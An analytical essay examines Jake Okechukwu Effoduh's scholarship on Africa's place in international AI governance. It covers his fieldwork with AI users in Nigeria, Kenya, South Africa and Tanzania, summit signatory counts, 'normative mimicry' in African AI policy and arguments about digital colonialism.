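# Jake Okechukwu Effoduh on African and Global South participation in international AI governance

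## Effoduh's work, his fieldwork and his legal approach

Jake Okechukwu Effoduh is a Nigerian human rights lawyer who teaches technology law at Toronto Metropolitan University in Canada. He writes about international AI governance, meaning the treaties, principles, technical standards and summits through which governments and companies try to agree on how people may build and use artificial intelligence. He mainly argues that Africa and other formerly colonised regions have little part in writing these rules, although AI firms draw on their data and labour, and that international law helps maintain this arrangement. He bases this argument partly on legal theory and partly on fieldwork between 2020 and 2023 in several African countries, where he interviewed people who had begun to use AI at work.

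### From human rights practice to AI

Effoduh earned his law degree at the University of Abuja and qualified as a barrister in Nigeria in 2011. *About Jake Effoduh*, on his own website, lists advocacy within the human rights system of ECOWAS (the Economic Community of West African States, which has its own court), before the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and at the United Nations Human Rights Council. He also presented two national radio programmes for twelve years, covering subjects including police brutality and forced disappearances. He told Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, where he later studied, that with some interviewees "I felt like I should have been leading them to court." According to the Green Institute's short biography, *Jake Effoduh*, he also founded Law2Go, a digital library of human rights law and legal services for Nigerians.

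Effoduh's interest in AI dates from 2016, when he sat on a panel about regulating it at a World Economic Forum meeting in China. His dissertation at Osgoode is titled *Masquerade Dance in Tennis Shoes*. According to Osgoode Hall Law School's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, he set out to learn whether and how AI gains legitimacy in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and how that affects human rights there. He also wanted to find out whether AI could ease, or would worsen, a "legitimization crisis" that scholars think holds back the region's human rights activists. Legitimacy here depends on official acceptance as much as on public opinion. In *7 Ways that African States are Legitimizing Artificial Intelligence* (2023, first published in 2020), Effoduh lists writing national AI strategies first among the ways governments confer legitimacy.

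He joined his present faculty, the Lincoln Alexander School of Law, on 1 January 2024, according to Osgoode Hall Law School's *Nigerian Lawyer secures appointment at Canadian Law School*. Before that he was chief counsel of the Africa–Canada AI and Data Innovation Consortium, which uses AI and large datasets to prepare for pandemics. He sits on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Frontier Risks. He also trains judges, law teachers and legal officers in the use of AI for UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*.

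Effoduh's role in Nigeria's AI policy is less clear. In November 2021 he wrote *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria*, a brief for the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative. The profile that Osgoode published while he was a doctoral student credits him with "leading the drafting process" for the country's AI policy, but it does not identify the draft.

The dates point to the National Policy on Artificial Intelligence that Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) prepared in 2022 and 2023. According to the agency head's chronology in ITEdgeNews' *AI requires policies to guide its development and deployment in Nigeria* (2023), NITDA called for volunteers in August 2022, received 351 applications and picked 63 experts, who split into seven thematic clusters and met from October until 7 March 2023. The next day, Techeconomy's *National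 Policy on Artificial Intelligence Ready for Transmission to FEC* (2023) reported that the first draft was complete. Techeconomy does not mention Effoduh, so his link to this draft is inferred from the timing, and "leading" could mean several things in a group of 63 volunteers working with a government agency. His present university says only that he has "contributed" to AI policy in Nigeria and six other countries, which is the safer description.

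Nigeria's current National AI Strategy came later. The communications ministry announced that it would build on NITDA's work to write it, as IT Pulse reported. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) was still a draft in August 2024, and the OECD's policy database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), dates its publication to September 2025. Nothing connects Effoduh with writing the strategy. He has since criticised his country's efforts in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (2026), which treats Nigeria as a case of what he calls normative mimicry, the copying of foreign AI policies with little adaptation to local law and knowledge.

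### Third World Approaches to International Law

Effoduh calls himself a scholar of Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school whose members hold that international law grew out of colonial rule and still sustains unequal power between states. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites the Indian jurist Bhupinder Chimni, who is among the school's best-known scholars. TWAIL scholars point out that European empires used legal doctrine to justify their rule over other peoples. When the colonies became independent, they joined the system as formal equals, but others had already written its main rules. TWAIL scholars therefore look beyond a rule's wording and ask who gains from it, given who already holds the capital, technology and bargaining power.

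Bilateral investment treaties are a good example. Two states each promise to protect the other's investors, and typically let those investors bring a claim before international arbitrators if a new regulation damages their business. The wording binds both states equally. But suppose two hundred companies from the richer state operate in the poorer one and none operate in the other direction. Then only the poorer state will ever have to defend itself against a claim, or weigh the cost of a lawsuit before it regulates.

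Effoduh and Miracle Okumu Mudeyi, who was then training as an advocate at the Kenya School of Law, apply this to data in *TWAILing AI Governance* (2025). They write that such treaties prevent countries from passing laws that would cut foreign investors' profits, including data protection laws. That is too strong, because an investor who wins usually gets compensation and the law stays in force. It is more defensible to say that the risk of a large award makes a poor government hesitate. Effoduh and Mudeyi name no treaty or dispute in which this happened to a data law, and they report that Nigeria has adopted a regulation requiring companies to store certain data inside the country. They make a similar argument about the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property. These also apply to all members and, in their view, favour the corporations of rich countries, which own most of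 what the rules protect.

Effoduh and Mudeyi extend their argument from law to technology. They compare developers' frequent claim that AI is neutral with the colonial-era habit of presenting European law as universal. In both cases, the general language hides whose circumstances set the standard. Their example is facial recognition software that a company sells everywhere. If its engineers trained it mostly on lighter-skinned faces, it makes more mistakes with darker-skinned ones, and police who rely on it will stop the wrong people more often in some places than in others. A Carnegie Endowment essay similarly argues that supposedly universal principles such as "trustworthy" or "human-centered" AI carry assumptions from well-resourced countries.

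Effoduh and Mudeyi acknowledge the growing AI industries of Lagos, Nairobi, Johannesburg and Bangalore, but argue that these hubs often work within global standards and markets that may not suit local conditions. They may well be right. However, if both an absent industry and a thriving one count as evidence of domination, it is hard to say what would count against the thesis. TWAIL is most useful when it draws attention to a particular rule whose effects can be checked.

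"Global South" refers to the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and has largely replaced "Third World". The label is more political and economic than geographical, since much of the group lies north of the equator. In *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Effoduh grants that the term may be outdated and may suggest too simple a division of the world. He keeps it as a way of bringing in what he calls subaltern views, those of people whom the powerful seldom consult. The term is also a problem for his subject because it can cover both China, which builds frontier AI, and Chad, which does not. When he and Mudeyi list Beijing with Brussels and Washington among the places where others write the rules, they have to add an exception for the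 South's new economic powers.

### The fieldwork

The Carnegie article draws on Effoduh's doctoral research. He spent twenty months in sub-Saharan Africa over several trips and interviewed 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The Nigerian interviews took place in December 2020, from April to June 2021 and in November 2023. He worked in Kenya and Tanzania from December 2020 to February 2021 and again from August 2022 to October 2023, and in South Africa in June and July 2022 and from June to August 2023. His respondents included politicians, judges, software developers, farmers and traders. He does not say how he chose them, how many used AI themselves or how many had trouble with it, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the interviews.

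The article is about explainability, the degree to which the people affected by an AI system can understand why it gave a particular output. Effoduh uses the term more broadly than engineers, who tend to treat explainability as a property of the software, such as the ability to highlight the part of an X-ray that led to a diagnosis. In *Jake Effoduh on AI and the Global South* (Frazier, Effoduh and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare, he includes who made the system, where its data came from and whom the data represent, and he wants people to be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

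Much of what Effoduh found impressed him. Gold miners in South Africa's Witwatersrand Basin worked with sensors and an algorithm that flagged possible weaknesses in the mine. Dairy farmers in Kiambu County, Kenya, photographed their cows and received a diagnosis and treatment suggestions. He took this as a rebuttal of the idea that AI had yet to reach Africa. But he was troubled that hardly any of these users knew how the systems arrived at their results, or had anyone to ask. Most of the systems he came across were imported, and some ran on computers abroad, mainly in the United States.

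The currency dealers worked in Abuja, Nigeria's capital. Their app collected black-market exchange rates from informal sources in real time, charted them and produced forecasts. It depicted more than forty currencies but labelled the Nigerian naira "other", which confused new users and could lead to miscalculations. A developer could presumably fix the label quickly, but the dealers also had a more fundamental complaint. Customers asked where the forecasts came from, and the dealers wanted to name the people who built the system, to borrow some of their prestige, but had no way of finding out who they were. A diagram of the model's inner workings would not have met that need, because the dealers wanted somebody to vouch for it.

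In Kenya, herders who kept Boran and Sahiwal cattle complained that the image software regularly marked healthy animals as undernourished. These cattle are small and lean, walk long distances to graze and need less feed. The platform's "optimal weight" template looked like a Holstein, Angus or Hereford, which are larger breeds used in Western dairy and beef farming. The herders had no way to ask about the template or report their animals' breed. Some found it hard to justify buying the supplements the software recommended, even where, as Effoduh notes, the advice may have been sound.

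A lean cow can also be hungry, and a herder who has seen ten false alarms cannot tell whether the eleventh is real. An explanation that separated the signs of illness from the comparison of weights would have helped, but Effoduh concedes that explainability only makes users aware of faults like the template's and does not fix them. He is also tentative about the cause. He says that unrepresentative data "may be partly responsible", and he reports no veterinary examination of the cattle and no inspection of the data behind the software.

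Two smaller cases concern money. None of the credit-scoring tools he came across in the region could take account of a person's record in a *chama*, an informal savings group common in Kenya whose members pay in regularly and share the pooled funds, so someone with years of punctual contributions could appear to have no financial history. In the Lawfare interview, he describes a North American company's app to help people in Chad save for retirement. He says it failed because life expectancy there is below 65 and people needed their money immediately for food and school fees. The first reason is weak, because life expectancy at birth includes the many people who die as children and so understates how long a working adult can expect to live. The second is enough to explain the failure. A better explanation of the software would not have helped, because people had no use for the product.

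The cases show that imported systems can fit local conditions badly and that the people who depend on them may have no way to find out why. Because Effoduh chose the cases as illustrations, they can't be used to estimate how common this is. He also had no comparison group, such as herders using software from Nairobi, which might have had faults of its own.

They are weaker still as evidence about international rules. No treaty required anyone to show Kenyan herders a Hereford. The developer could have fixed the problem by testing the product on local cattle, or a Kenyan regulator could have by requiring such a test. The OECD's AI principles already call on those who deploy AI to give meaningful information appropriate to the context, but they are not binding, and the herders got no such information. This could support Effoduh's doubt that principles conceived in rich countries work elsewhere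 without translation. But it suggests just as strongly that enforcement, or a seller's interest in keeping its customers, matters more than who drafted the text.

### Human explainers

Of Effoduh's cases, only the one from Tanzania went well, and it led to his most original suggestion. A local women's health organisation was trying out an AI system that interpreted ultrasound scans. Staff swept a probe across a woman's abdomen, and the software turned the signals into images and simple graphics on a tablet. Poor women could get scans without travelling far or waiting a long time, and they were delighted to see their babies. But the system sometimes signalled a possible problem without giving a reason, or changed its assessment from one scan to the next. Some women grew worried or stopped trusting it.

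The organisation's staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the foreign developers for training. They learned how the system handled data, how to read its interface and how well it performed. Staff and volunteers then sat with the patients and went through the results in Swahili, using familiar anecdotes. They pointed out possible errors, said which women needed a follow-up and answered questions about pregnancy unrelated to the software. According to Effoduh, the women understood more and trusted the system more.

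He calls these people human "AI explainers" and compares them to griots, the oral historians of West Africa, who have for centuries used music, storytelling and mediation to interpret events for their communities. In Senegal, some griots already help people make sense of digital media. Effoduh would like explainers to have recognised roles, and also sees them as a check on biased or decontextualised results. More technically, he also thinks users should be able to have explanations generated in their own language and idiom.

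Effoduh gives no figures for what explainers would cost. In the Lawfare interview he calls bottom-up work in general, meaning the effort to learn what people want from AI, "very expensive". In Tanzania much of the expense was hidden, because the organisation already employed people who knew both the medicine and the patients, and the developers agreed to teach them. The dealers in Abuja had no such organisation and could not reach their developers. Access to the developers may therefore have mattered more than the griot-like figure at the bedside. Training would also have to continue because, as Effoduh points out, AI systems change as they take in new data. A midwife who learned the limits of one version may misdescribe the next.

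If the software gives no reason for flagging a measurement, a midwife can only guess why it flagged a particular woman's scan, and more money would not change that. She can still usefully explain what such a measurement usually means and how often the system errs. Effoduh lists greater trust as a benefit, but he reports no check on whether the scans were right. The system is still in its trial phase, and a midwife whom patients like could persuade them to accept a wrong result as easily as a correct one. So it matters whether she is free to tell a patient to ignore the system, which depends a good deal on who pays her.

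## Who writes the rules: the argument about under-representation

Effoduh makes his case about international rules most fully in *TWAILing AI Governance*, the article he wrote with Mudeyi in 2025. They do not number their steps, but the argument about representation comes down to four claims:

1. Richer states draft most of the rules that shape AI policy in Africa.
2. Those states' worries decide what the rules are about.
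3. African governments lack the weight to change the agenda, so they adapt to norms they had little part in making.
4. The norms therefore suit African conditions badly and lack legitimacy there.

Effoduh and Mudeyi liken the result to the legal codes that colonial powers once imposed. Their two examples are the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's AI Act, which they trace to "boardrooms in Brussels, Washington, and Beijing". They do not discuss the AI summits or most of the other forums below, though the evidence from those forums is relevant to their argument. The claim about drafting is the easiest to check, because most forums publish lists of member or signatory countries.

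### The OECD and the Global Partnership

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based group of 38 mostly rich countries, none of them African. It adopted its AI principles in May 2019. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its 36 members at the time signed them, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. No African country signed until Egypt did in 2021, according to the OECD.

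"Beijing" is a mistake, because China wrote neither the OECD principles nor the AI Act. The United States, one of many countries behind the principles, signed them and China did not, as Agence Europe reported at the time. A few weeks later China endorsed a G20 text that drew on them, but others had already done the drafting. The AI Act is EU legislation, which Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, trace to plans that the European Commission published in 2018. Costa Rica and Peru also signed the principles, although signing does not mean they helped draft the text. The exception that Effoduh and Mudeyi make for the South's economic powers does not cover either country. Their main point still holds for Africa, since none of the first 42 signatories was African.

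The AI Act is also different because the EU was legislating for its own market. It had no more obligation to include Kenya than Kenya has to include Denmark when it writes a data protection law. The Act reaches Africa through trade, because a company in Nairobi that wants to sell certain AI systems in Europe has to comply. The complaint here is about market power, and sending more African delegates to international meetings would do little to address it.

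The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings governments and experts together to work on the responsible use of AI. Fifteen founding members, none of them African, launched it in 2020. It merged into the OECD's AI work in July 2024, and every OECD country is now a member. The OECD has counted 46 GPAI member countries since February 2026, and only Senegal is African.

The widest count comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the Secretary-General convened in 2023. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, GPAI and the first two AI summits. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them. That is well over half of the UN's 193 members, and it is much better evidence for Effoduh and Mudeyi than the report's other figure, that seven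 countries had joined all of the initiatives. The other figure means little because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have joined all seven.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Each summit ended with a declaration that governments could sign. The table counts only countries, not the EU or other organisations.

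| Text or body | Countries | African countries | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, first signatories (2019) | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPAI members (2026) | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| Bletchley (2023) | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Seoul, leaders (2024) | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Seoul, ministers (2024) | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Paris (2025) | 58 | 7 | 12% |
| New Delhi (2026) | 90 | 12 | 13% |

Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28%. The number of African signatories quadrupled between the Bletchley and New Delhi AI summits, but Africa's share of all signatories hardly changed.

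Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the three African countries at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the first day at Seoul, the leaders of ten countries agreed a declaration, none of them African, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined a longer statement by ministers the next day, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications as the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The same three signed in Paris, along with Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission, according to the list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), while the United States and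 Britain did not sign.

Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, reported that only 11 African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, out of 92 countries that attended. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has twelve: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. Ninety-two is the total number of endorsers, including the EU and a UN agricultural fund. About 118 countries attended, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Even with the corrected count, only about 22% of African states endorsed the text, against 56% of all other UN members.

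Nalwoga suspects that the organisers consulted Africans too little, or that the agenda did not match their priorities. A busy ministry could also reasonably have ignored the declaration, which is voluntary and in which endorsers mostly just "take note" of various platforms and guidelines. Nigeria signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but not in New Delhi, the only summit that a developing country hosted alone, and India is unlikely to have shut Nigeria out. A low count of signatures does not by itself prove exclusion, because it partly reflects what governments thought was worth signing.

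### The United Nations

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the best counter-example to the claim about drafting. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted it in November 2021, including nearly every African country. The United States was not a member at the time. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, chaired the expert group that drafted it. Like the OECD principles, it is not binding. Effoduh and Mudeyi don't mention it, although it was nearly four years old when they wrote.

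African experts also sat on the UN's advisory body. One of its two co-chairs, James Manyika, was born in Zimbabwe and is a senior executive at Google. Whether he counts as African representation depends on whether one goes by birthplace or employer, and the forums' lists are not enough to decide which to use.

In 2024 UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised two new AI bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and can assess evidence but not make rules. The General Assembly's rules for the panel require geographical balance and allow no more than two members of the same nationality. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, and its members include Africans.

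The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member. Visas were a problem at its meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Switzerland requires visas from ordinary passport holders of every African country except Mauritius and Seychelles, so a researcher from Lagos may need weeks of paperwork to attend, while her colleague from Munich can take a train. Ministers with diplomatic passports usually have less trouble. As a result, many African governments can attend an open forum with few of the African academics and activists who might contradict them.

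The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. No African state takes part in the talks, but neither does Germany or Japan. If those talks come to matter most, the division between insiders and outsiders will not be between North and South.

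### Presence, influence and benefit

Counting signatures measures presence. Effoduh and Mudeyi care more about influence, meaning whether a text changed because an African government wanted it to, and presumably most about benefit, meaning whether anyone in Africa is better off. Presence, influence and benefit do not always occur together. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on skills and training before the New Delhi summit, which probably gave it more influence than Botswana gained by signing. A Kenyan patient may benefit from a European rule on testing medical software that no Kenyan helped write.

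Influence is hard to measure, but the Global Digital Compact offers a rough test. The 55-member African Union prepared its Continental AI Strategy largely for the Compact's negotiations. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the AU Commission, told ministers in July 2024 that the strategy and a companion document would "serve as advocacy instruments" for Africa's common position. The ministers adopted the strategy about two months before the negotiations ended in September, and UN negotiators had released their first draft in April. Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the strategy achieved much. The Compact's main results on AI were the panel and the dialogue, which left hardly any room for the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that Faki had mentioned. Comparing the drafts line by line with African submissions would reveal more about African influence than another count of the countries represented.

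In a report covered by iAfrica (2026) in May, the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, came to a similar conclusion about Africa and Europe. It found that Africa's ability to regulate AI had grown considerably, but its influence over global rules had not. The Lawyers Hub wants a regular dialogue between AU and EU regulators and a $200 million fund for African AI governance.

The agenda has changed more than the signature counts indicate. At Bletchley, governments focused on the most capable models and on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned the development gap only in passing. In Paris, the first listed priority was to make AI more accessible and reduce digital divides, and the signatories also addressed jobs and linguistic diversity. In New Delhi, the headings were mostly about access, skills and growth. The claim that rich countries' worries set the agenda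 therefore describes 2023 better than 2026. However, the New Delhi text contains very little that would oblige a rich country to share anything.

Effoduh and Mudeyi are less convincing when they say which worries are foreign. They describe privacy and transparency as anxieties of the Global North that crowd out more urgent matters, such as labour conditions and control over data. But Kenya has its own data protection law. Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's eyes to create digital identities, breached that law several times, according to research that Yilma and Wodajo summarise. The currency dealers and herders in Effoduh's own fieldwork had also found transparency lacking.

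### Normative mimicry

Effoduh also argues that African governments copy rules from elsewhere, a practice he calls normative mimicry. He develops this charge in his 2026 article in *Science and Public Policy*, using the AU strategy, Morocco and Nigeria as cases. In his view, this copying, together with dependence on outsiders, narrows the choices open to African governments while they speak of digital sovereignty.

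Yilma and Wodajo, who edited the special section in which Effoduh's article appeared, give evidence about how the AU strategy was drafted. AU ministers had asked for a working group on AI in 2019, but most of the drafting was done hurriedly between April and July 2024. That March, the OECD had hosted a meeting with the drafters, partly to share "best practices" for the strategy. The drafters then wrote that African governance would consider such practices from around the world, and gave as examples the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and Britain's AI regulation. Canada had not enacted its bill, and Britain had no such regulation. These errors strongly suggest that the drafters were looking abroad in a hurry.

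But not all of the borrowing was from rich countries. In the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the AU Commission thanks UNESCO for technical support and credits experts from African governments and regional bodies. Any ideas the drafters took from UNESCO's recommendation came from a text that African states had helped to write and had already adopted, so "external" doesn't describe those ideas well.

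The evidence on Morocco is more mixed. Morocco has proposed an AI law with a new regulatory agency, without first adopting a national strategy. Ogoh, Eke and Stahl (2026), in *AI governance in North Africa*, compared policy documents from Morocco and its neighbours with the AU strategy. According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary, they found that North African policy is moving closer to that of Europe and North America, and away from the AU's apparently more African approach. This supports Effoduh on Morocco but fits less well with his treatment of the AU strategy as another example of the same pattern. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, attributes Morocco's alignment with EU norms to a practical motive, its wish to serve customers in Europe.

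A Nigerian national agency ran the drafting of the earlier policy, so if the text resembles foreign ones, the reason can't simply be that outsiders kept Nigerians from drafting it. People copy for many reasons, including admiration, lack of time and the hope of foreign funding, and each needs a different remedy.

In 2014 the AU adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on data protection, cybercrime and electronic commerce. Most member states were slow to ratify it, and many based their national laws on European models instead. Yilma and Wodajo attribute this partly to the treaty's brevity. Whatever the reason, these states' choice of European models when an African one was available also weakens the claim that African states adapt to foreign norms because they are "forced" to.

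### An act of defiance?

The 2026 article uses the AU strategy as one of its examples of mimicry, but Effoduh and Mudeyi had a much higher opinion of it in the 2025 article. They called it "an act of defiance against digital coloniality" and compared it with the nationalisation of natural resources after independence. They praised its support for cooperation among African and other Southern countries, and its insistence that AI should suit local conditions.

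The dates make it less likely that Effoduh changed his mind. All the contributors to the special section presented first drafts at a workshop in Zurich in late June 2025, and the article with Mudeyi came out later that summer. The difference may be partly due to his co-author or to the purpose of each piece. Effoduh and Mudeyi begin their reading by saying that the strategy "can be framed" as a response of the kind they favour, as advocates do when they interpret a document as favourably as they can.

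The two views are compatible if the strategy is defiant in its diplomatic aims but imitative in the regulation it uses to pursue them. A government can announce that it will control its own data and then copy a law from elsewhere to do so. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found something similar in 99 AU documents, which set out a future shaped to African needs rather than only reacting to events elsewhere, but were mostly non-binding and poorly coordinated.

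The stronger versions do conflict. Effoduh and Mudeyi also write that the strategy reimagines AI governance as a project in which African states "dictate the terms of their digital future". Effoduh cannot hold both this view and the view that the strategy is part of a pattern that constrains those states' policy autonomy. The critical reading has better evidence, because Yilma and Wodajo can point to the rushed drafting and the list of foreign laws, while Effoduh and Mudeyi rely on the strategy's declared intentions.

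### The case for borrowing

A state with few regulators has good reasons to borrow another jurisdiction's rules. Suppose an African health ministry has four people to supervise medical software. If it adopts rules close to Europe's, foreign sellers can submit the safety documents they already have, and the four officials can use guidance written by much larger agencies. Local companies that comply at home will also have met most of the requirements for selling in Europe. An original law would have to offer enough to make up for losing these advantages.

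In *AI regulation in Africa*, Yilma and Mutung'u point out that many African countries modelled data protection laws on European ones but then failed to set up or fund the agencies meant to enforce them. AI bills in Kenya and Ethiopia now follow the EU in sorting systems by risk, banning those with the highest risk and placing lighter duties on the rest. Yilma and Mutung'u do not think this approach is wrong in itself, but they object that legislators chose it before asking how companies and governments use AI in their countries and who gets hurt. They suggest a moratorium on high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare until someone has examined these questions.

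Rules written locally do not necessarily fit better. Ethiopia's AI Institute develops and sells AI products and also has powers to regulate private companies' AI research and development, so it would be supervising its own competitors. Ethiopia did not take this arrangement from the EU. The draft law would further define the institute's regulatory powers and add criminal penalties, whereas the EU relies mainly on fines.

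Ugwumba (2026) argues in *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* that African governments' own AI strategies rest on "development", which does not work as a regulatory concept and leaves room for regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves those it should control. If he is right, an African AI law could be weak even with no European drafting in it.

Borrowing works best for the parts of a rule that do not depend on place. A seller's record of how it tested its software is as useful in Nairobi as in Paris, but the test results may not be, because a system that performed well on European patients or Hereford cattle can fail on other patients or breeds. The ministry's four officials could accept the foreign paperwork and require one additional test on local cases, which would be easy to write into law.

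## Data and labour: the argument about digital colonialism

In digital colonialism, foreign firms take data and labour from poorer countries and keep most of the value. Effoduh and his colleagues Kingsley Eze and Victor Ufot, who also use the term "digital extractivism", draw on three scholars. In a 2019 article, Michael Kwet described the power of American technology companies in the Global South as a new imperialism. In their book *The Costs of Connection*, also from 2019, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued that companies now appropriate everyday life as data, much as empires once appropriated land.

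Kwet is mainly concerned with who owns the software, networks and cloud services. Ownership gives foreign companies power over a country's politics and culture as well as its economy, as Salami explains in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (2024). Couldry and Mejias think companies treat people as colonial subjects everywhere, including in rich countries, so a Canadian whose phone tracks her is one too. Kwet's version suits Effoduh's argument better because theirs explains less about Africa in particular.

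Digital colonialism differs from ordinary trade dependence because users of a digital product also supply raw material for its next version, so the supplier's lead can grow as they use it. A country that imports all its tractors also depends on foreign suppliers, but the manufacturer gets only the price. For *AI Ethical Challenges*, Abraham, Sutanto and colleagues interviewed 45 system developers in West Africa and concluded that the region relies heavily on foreign vendors. They compare this to colonialism, but reliance on vendors alone is closer to importing tractors.

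Digital colonialism also differs from a violation of privacy. A Kenyan bank that leaks its customers' records violates their privacy without any foreign involvement. A foreign company could collect anonymised data with everyone's permission and keep all the profit without violating anyone's privacy.

### The diagnosis app

Effoduh and Mudeyi argue that large technology companies, mostly from the Global North, gather Africans' data, usually without consent, payment or oversight. The companies use it to improve AI models they own. Investment treaties and intellectual property rules limit what African states can do about this. The pattern therefore repeats colonial extraction, in which raw materials left the continent and enriched others.

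Effoduh and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could happen. A foreign company offers people in a developing country a free app that diagnoses diseases. The app collects millions of medical images or health records, and the company trains its AI on them and sells the resulting product worldwide. The company has no obligation to share the profits, or even what it learned, with the country the data came from.

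Suppose a woman in Kisumu photographs a rash and the app correctly identifies it. She probably gets more than her picture is worth, because one image adds almost nothing to a model. Millions of images are valuable, but nobody bargains on behalf of the millions of patients who supply them. She may have ticked a consent box, but she could not have negotiated the terms, and the nearest dermatologist may be hours away. The loss in this example is mostly the better deal the country could have had, since a health ministry could have asked for a share of the revenue or a discount on the finished product.

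The claim that African data improves foreign products needs more evidence. Effoduh and Mudeyi do not estimate how much African data contributes, and they write that developers train AI largely on data from the world's powerful countries. If so, African data cannot account for much of these models' present value, though it could matter a lot for a particular product, such as a malaria test. Salami cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that she says tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them in Britain and the United States. The Kenyan vote came after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, so it can't have been a test for either.

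The digital colonialism argument is also in tension with Effoduh's fieldwork. He found that imported software worked badly, perhaps partly because it reflected other places and other cattle. An app trained on Kenyan skin would probably serve Kenyans better. He can hold both views if he objects to the terms on which companies collect data rather than to the collection itself.

A recent dispute over health data resembles the example, except that a government made the demand. Sharon Lerner and Anna Maria Barry-Jester reported for ProPublica (republished by Techdirt in July 2026) that the United States had made health aid to African countries conditional on access to their citizens' health data. Uganda agreed in December 2025, when it stood to lose more than a billion dollars for fighting HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, called the choice "the essence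 of digital colonialism". Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the initial deals.

Uganda consented explicitly but hardly freely, because it needed aid. This case is better evidence of unequal bargaining than the hypothetical app, although it does not show that anyone used the records to train AI. No change to investment or intellectual property law would remove Uganda's need for aid.

### Free Basics

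Effoduh and Mudeyi's own example is Free Basics, a Facebook service that let mobile phone users visit a small selection of websites without paying for data. They say it "turned out to be a data-harvesting operation" that gave Africans little in return.

Salami makes a similar claim, citing a 2017 Guardian article about research by Global Voices, an international network of writers and digital rights advocates. Its researchers tried the service in Kenya, Ghana and four other countries. They found that it served local languages poorly, favoured content from American and British companies, and let Facebook collect large amounts of metadata, meaning records of which sites people visited and when. These findings support the claim that Facebook gathered data and offered a rather poor version of the internet, but they do not show that collecting data was the purpose of the service or that Facebook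 trained AI on that data.

Governments were able to stop Free Basics. In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on the content, and Facebook withdrew the service from the country. The regulator acted on pricing and equal access to the internet, and did not need a data protection law. But India is a huge market, and Facebook could more easily have accepted a ban by Malawi.

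Egypt is a closer test. Free Basics stopped there in December 2015, when the government did not renew its permit. Reuters later reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Facebook had refused to let the government spy on users. An African state could therefore shut the service down, but it may have done so because it could not spy on users, a motive that would alarm Effoduh and Mudeyi more than the service did.

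### Treaties and intellectual property

Effoduh and Mudeyi acknowledge that African governments could have passed stronger data protection laws, but partly blame bilateral investment treaties. The links beside this claim appear to lead only to the general page for the World Investment Report, a UN survey.

No investor has used a treaty to defeat a data protection law in any well-known case. Egypt has an investment treaty with the United States, yet Facebook brought no known claim over Free Basics. The United States has no such treaty with Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, where Effoduh did most of his interviews. A company can sometimes get round the lack of a treaty by investing through a subsidiary in another country, such as the Netherlands, which has treaties with both Kenya and Nigeria.

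Many African countries have also passed the data protection laws that treaties supposedly prevent. Salami reports that 36 of 54 had such laws in 2023, but only 26 of the 36 had an authority to enforce them. No investment treaty forbids a government to create one.

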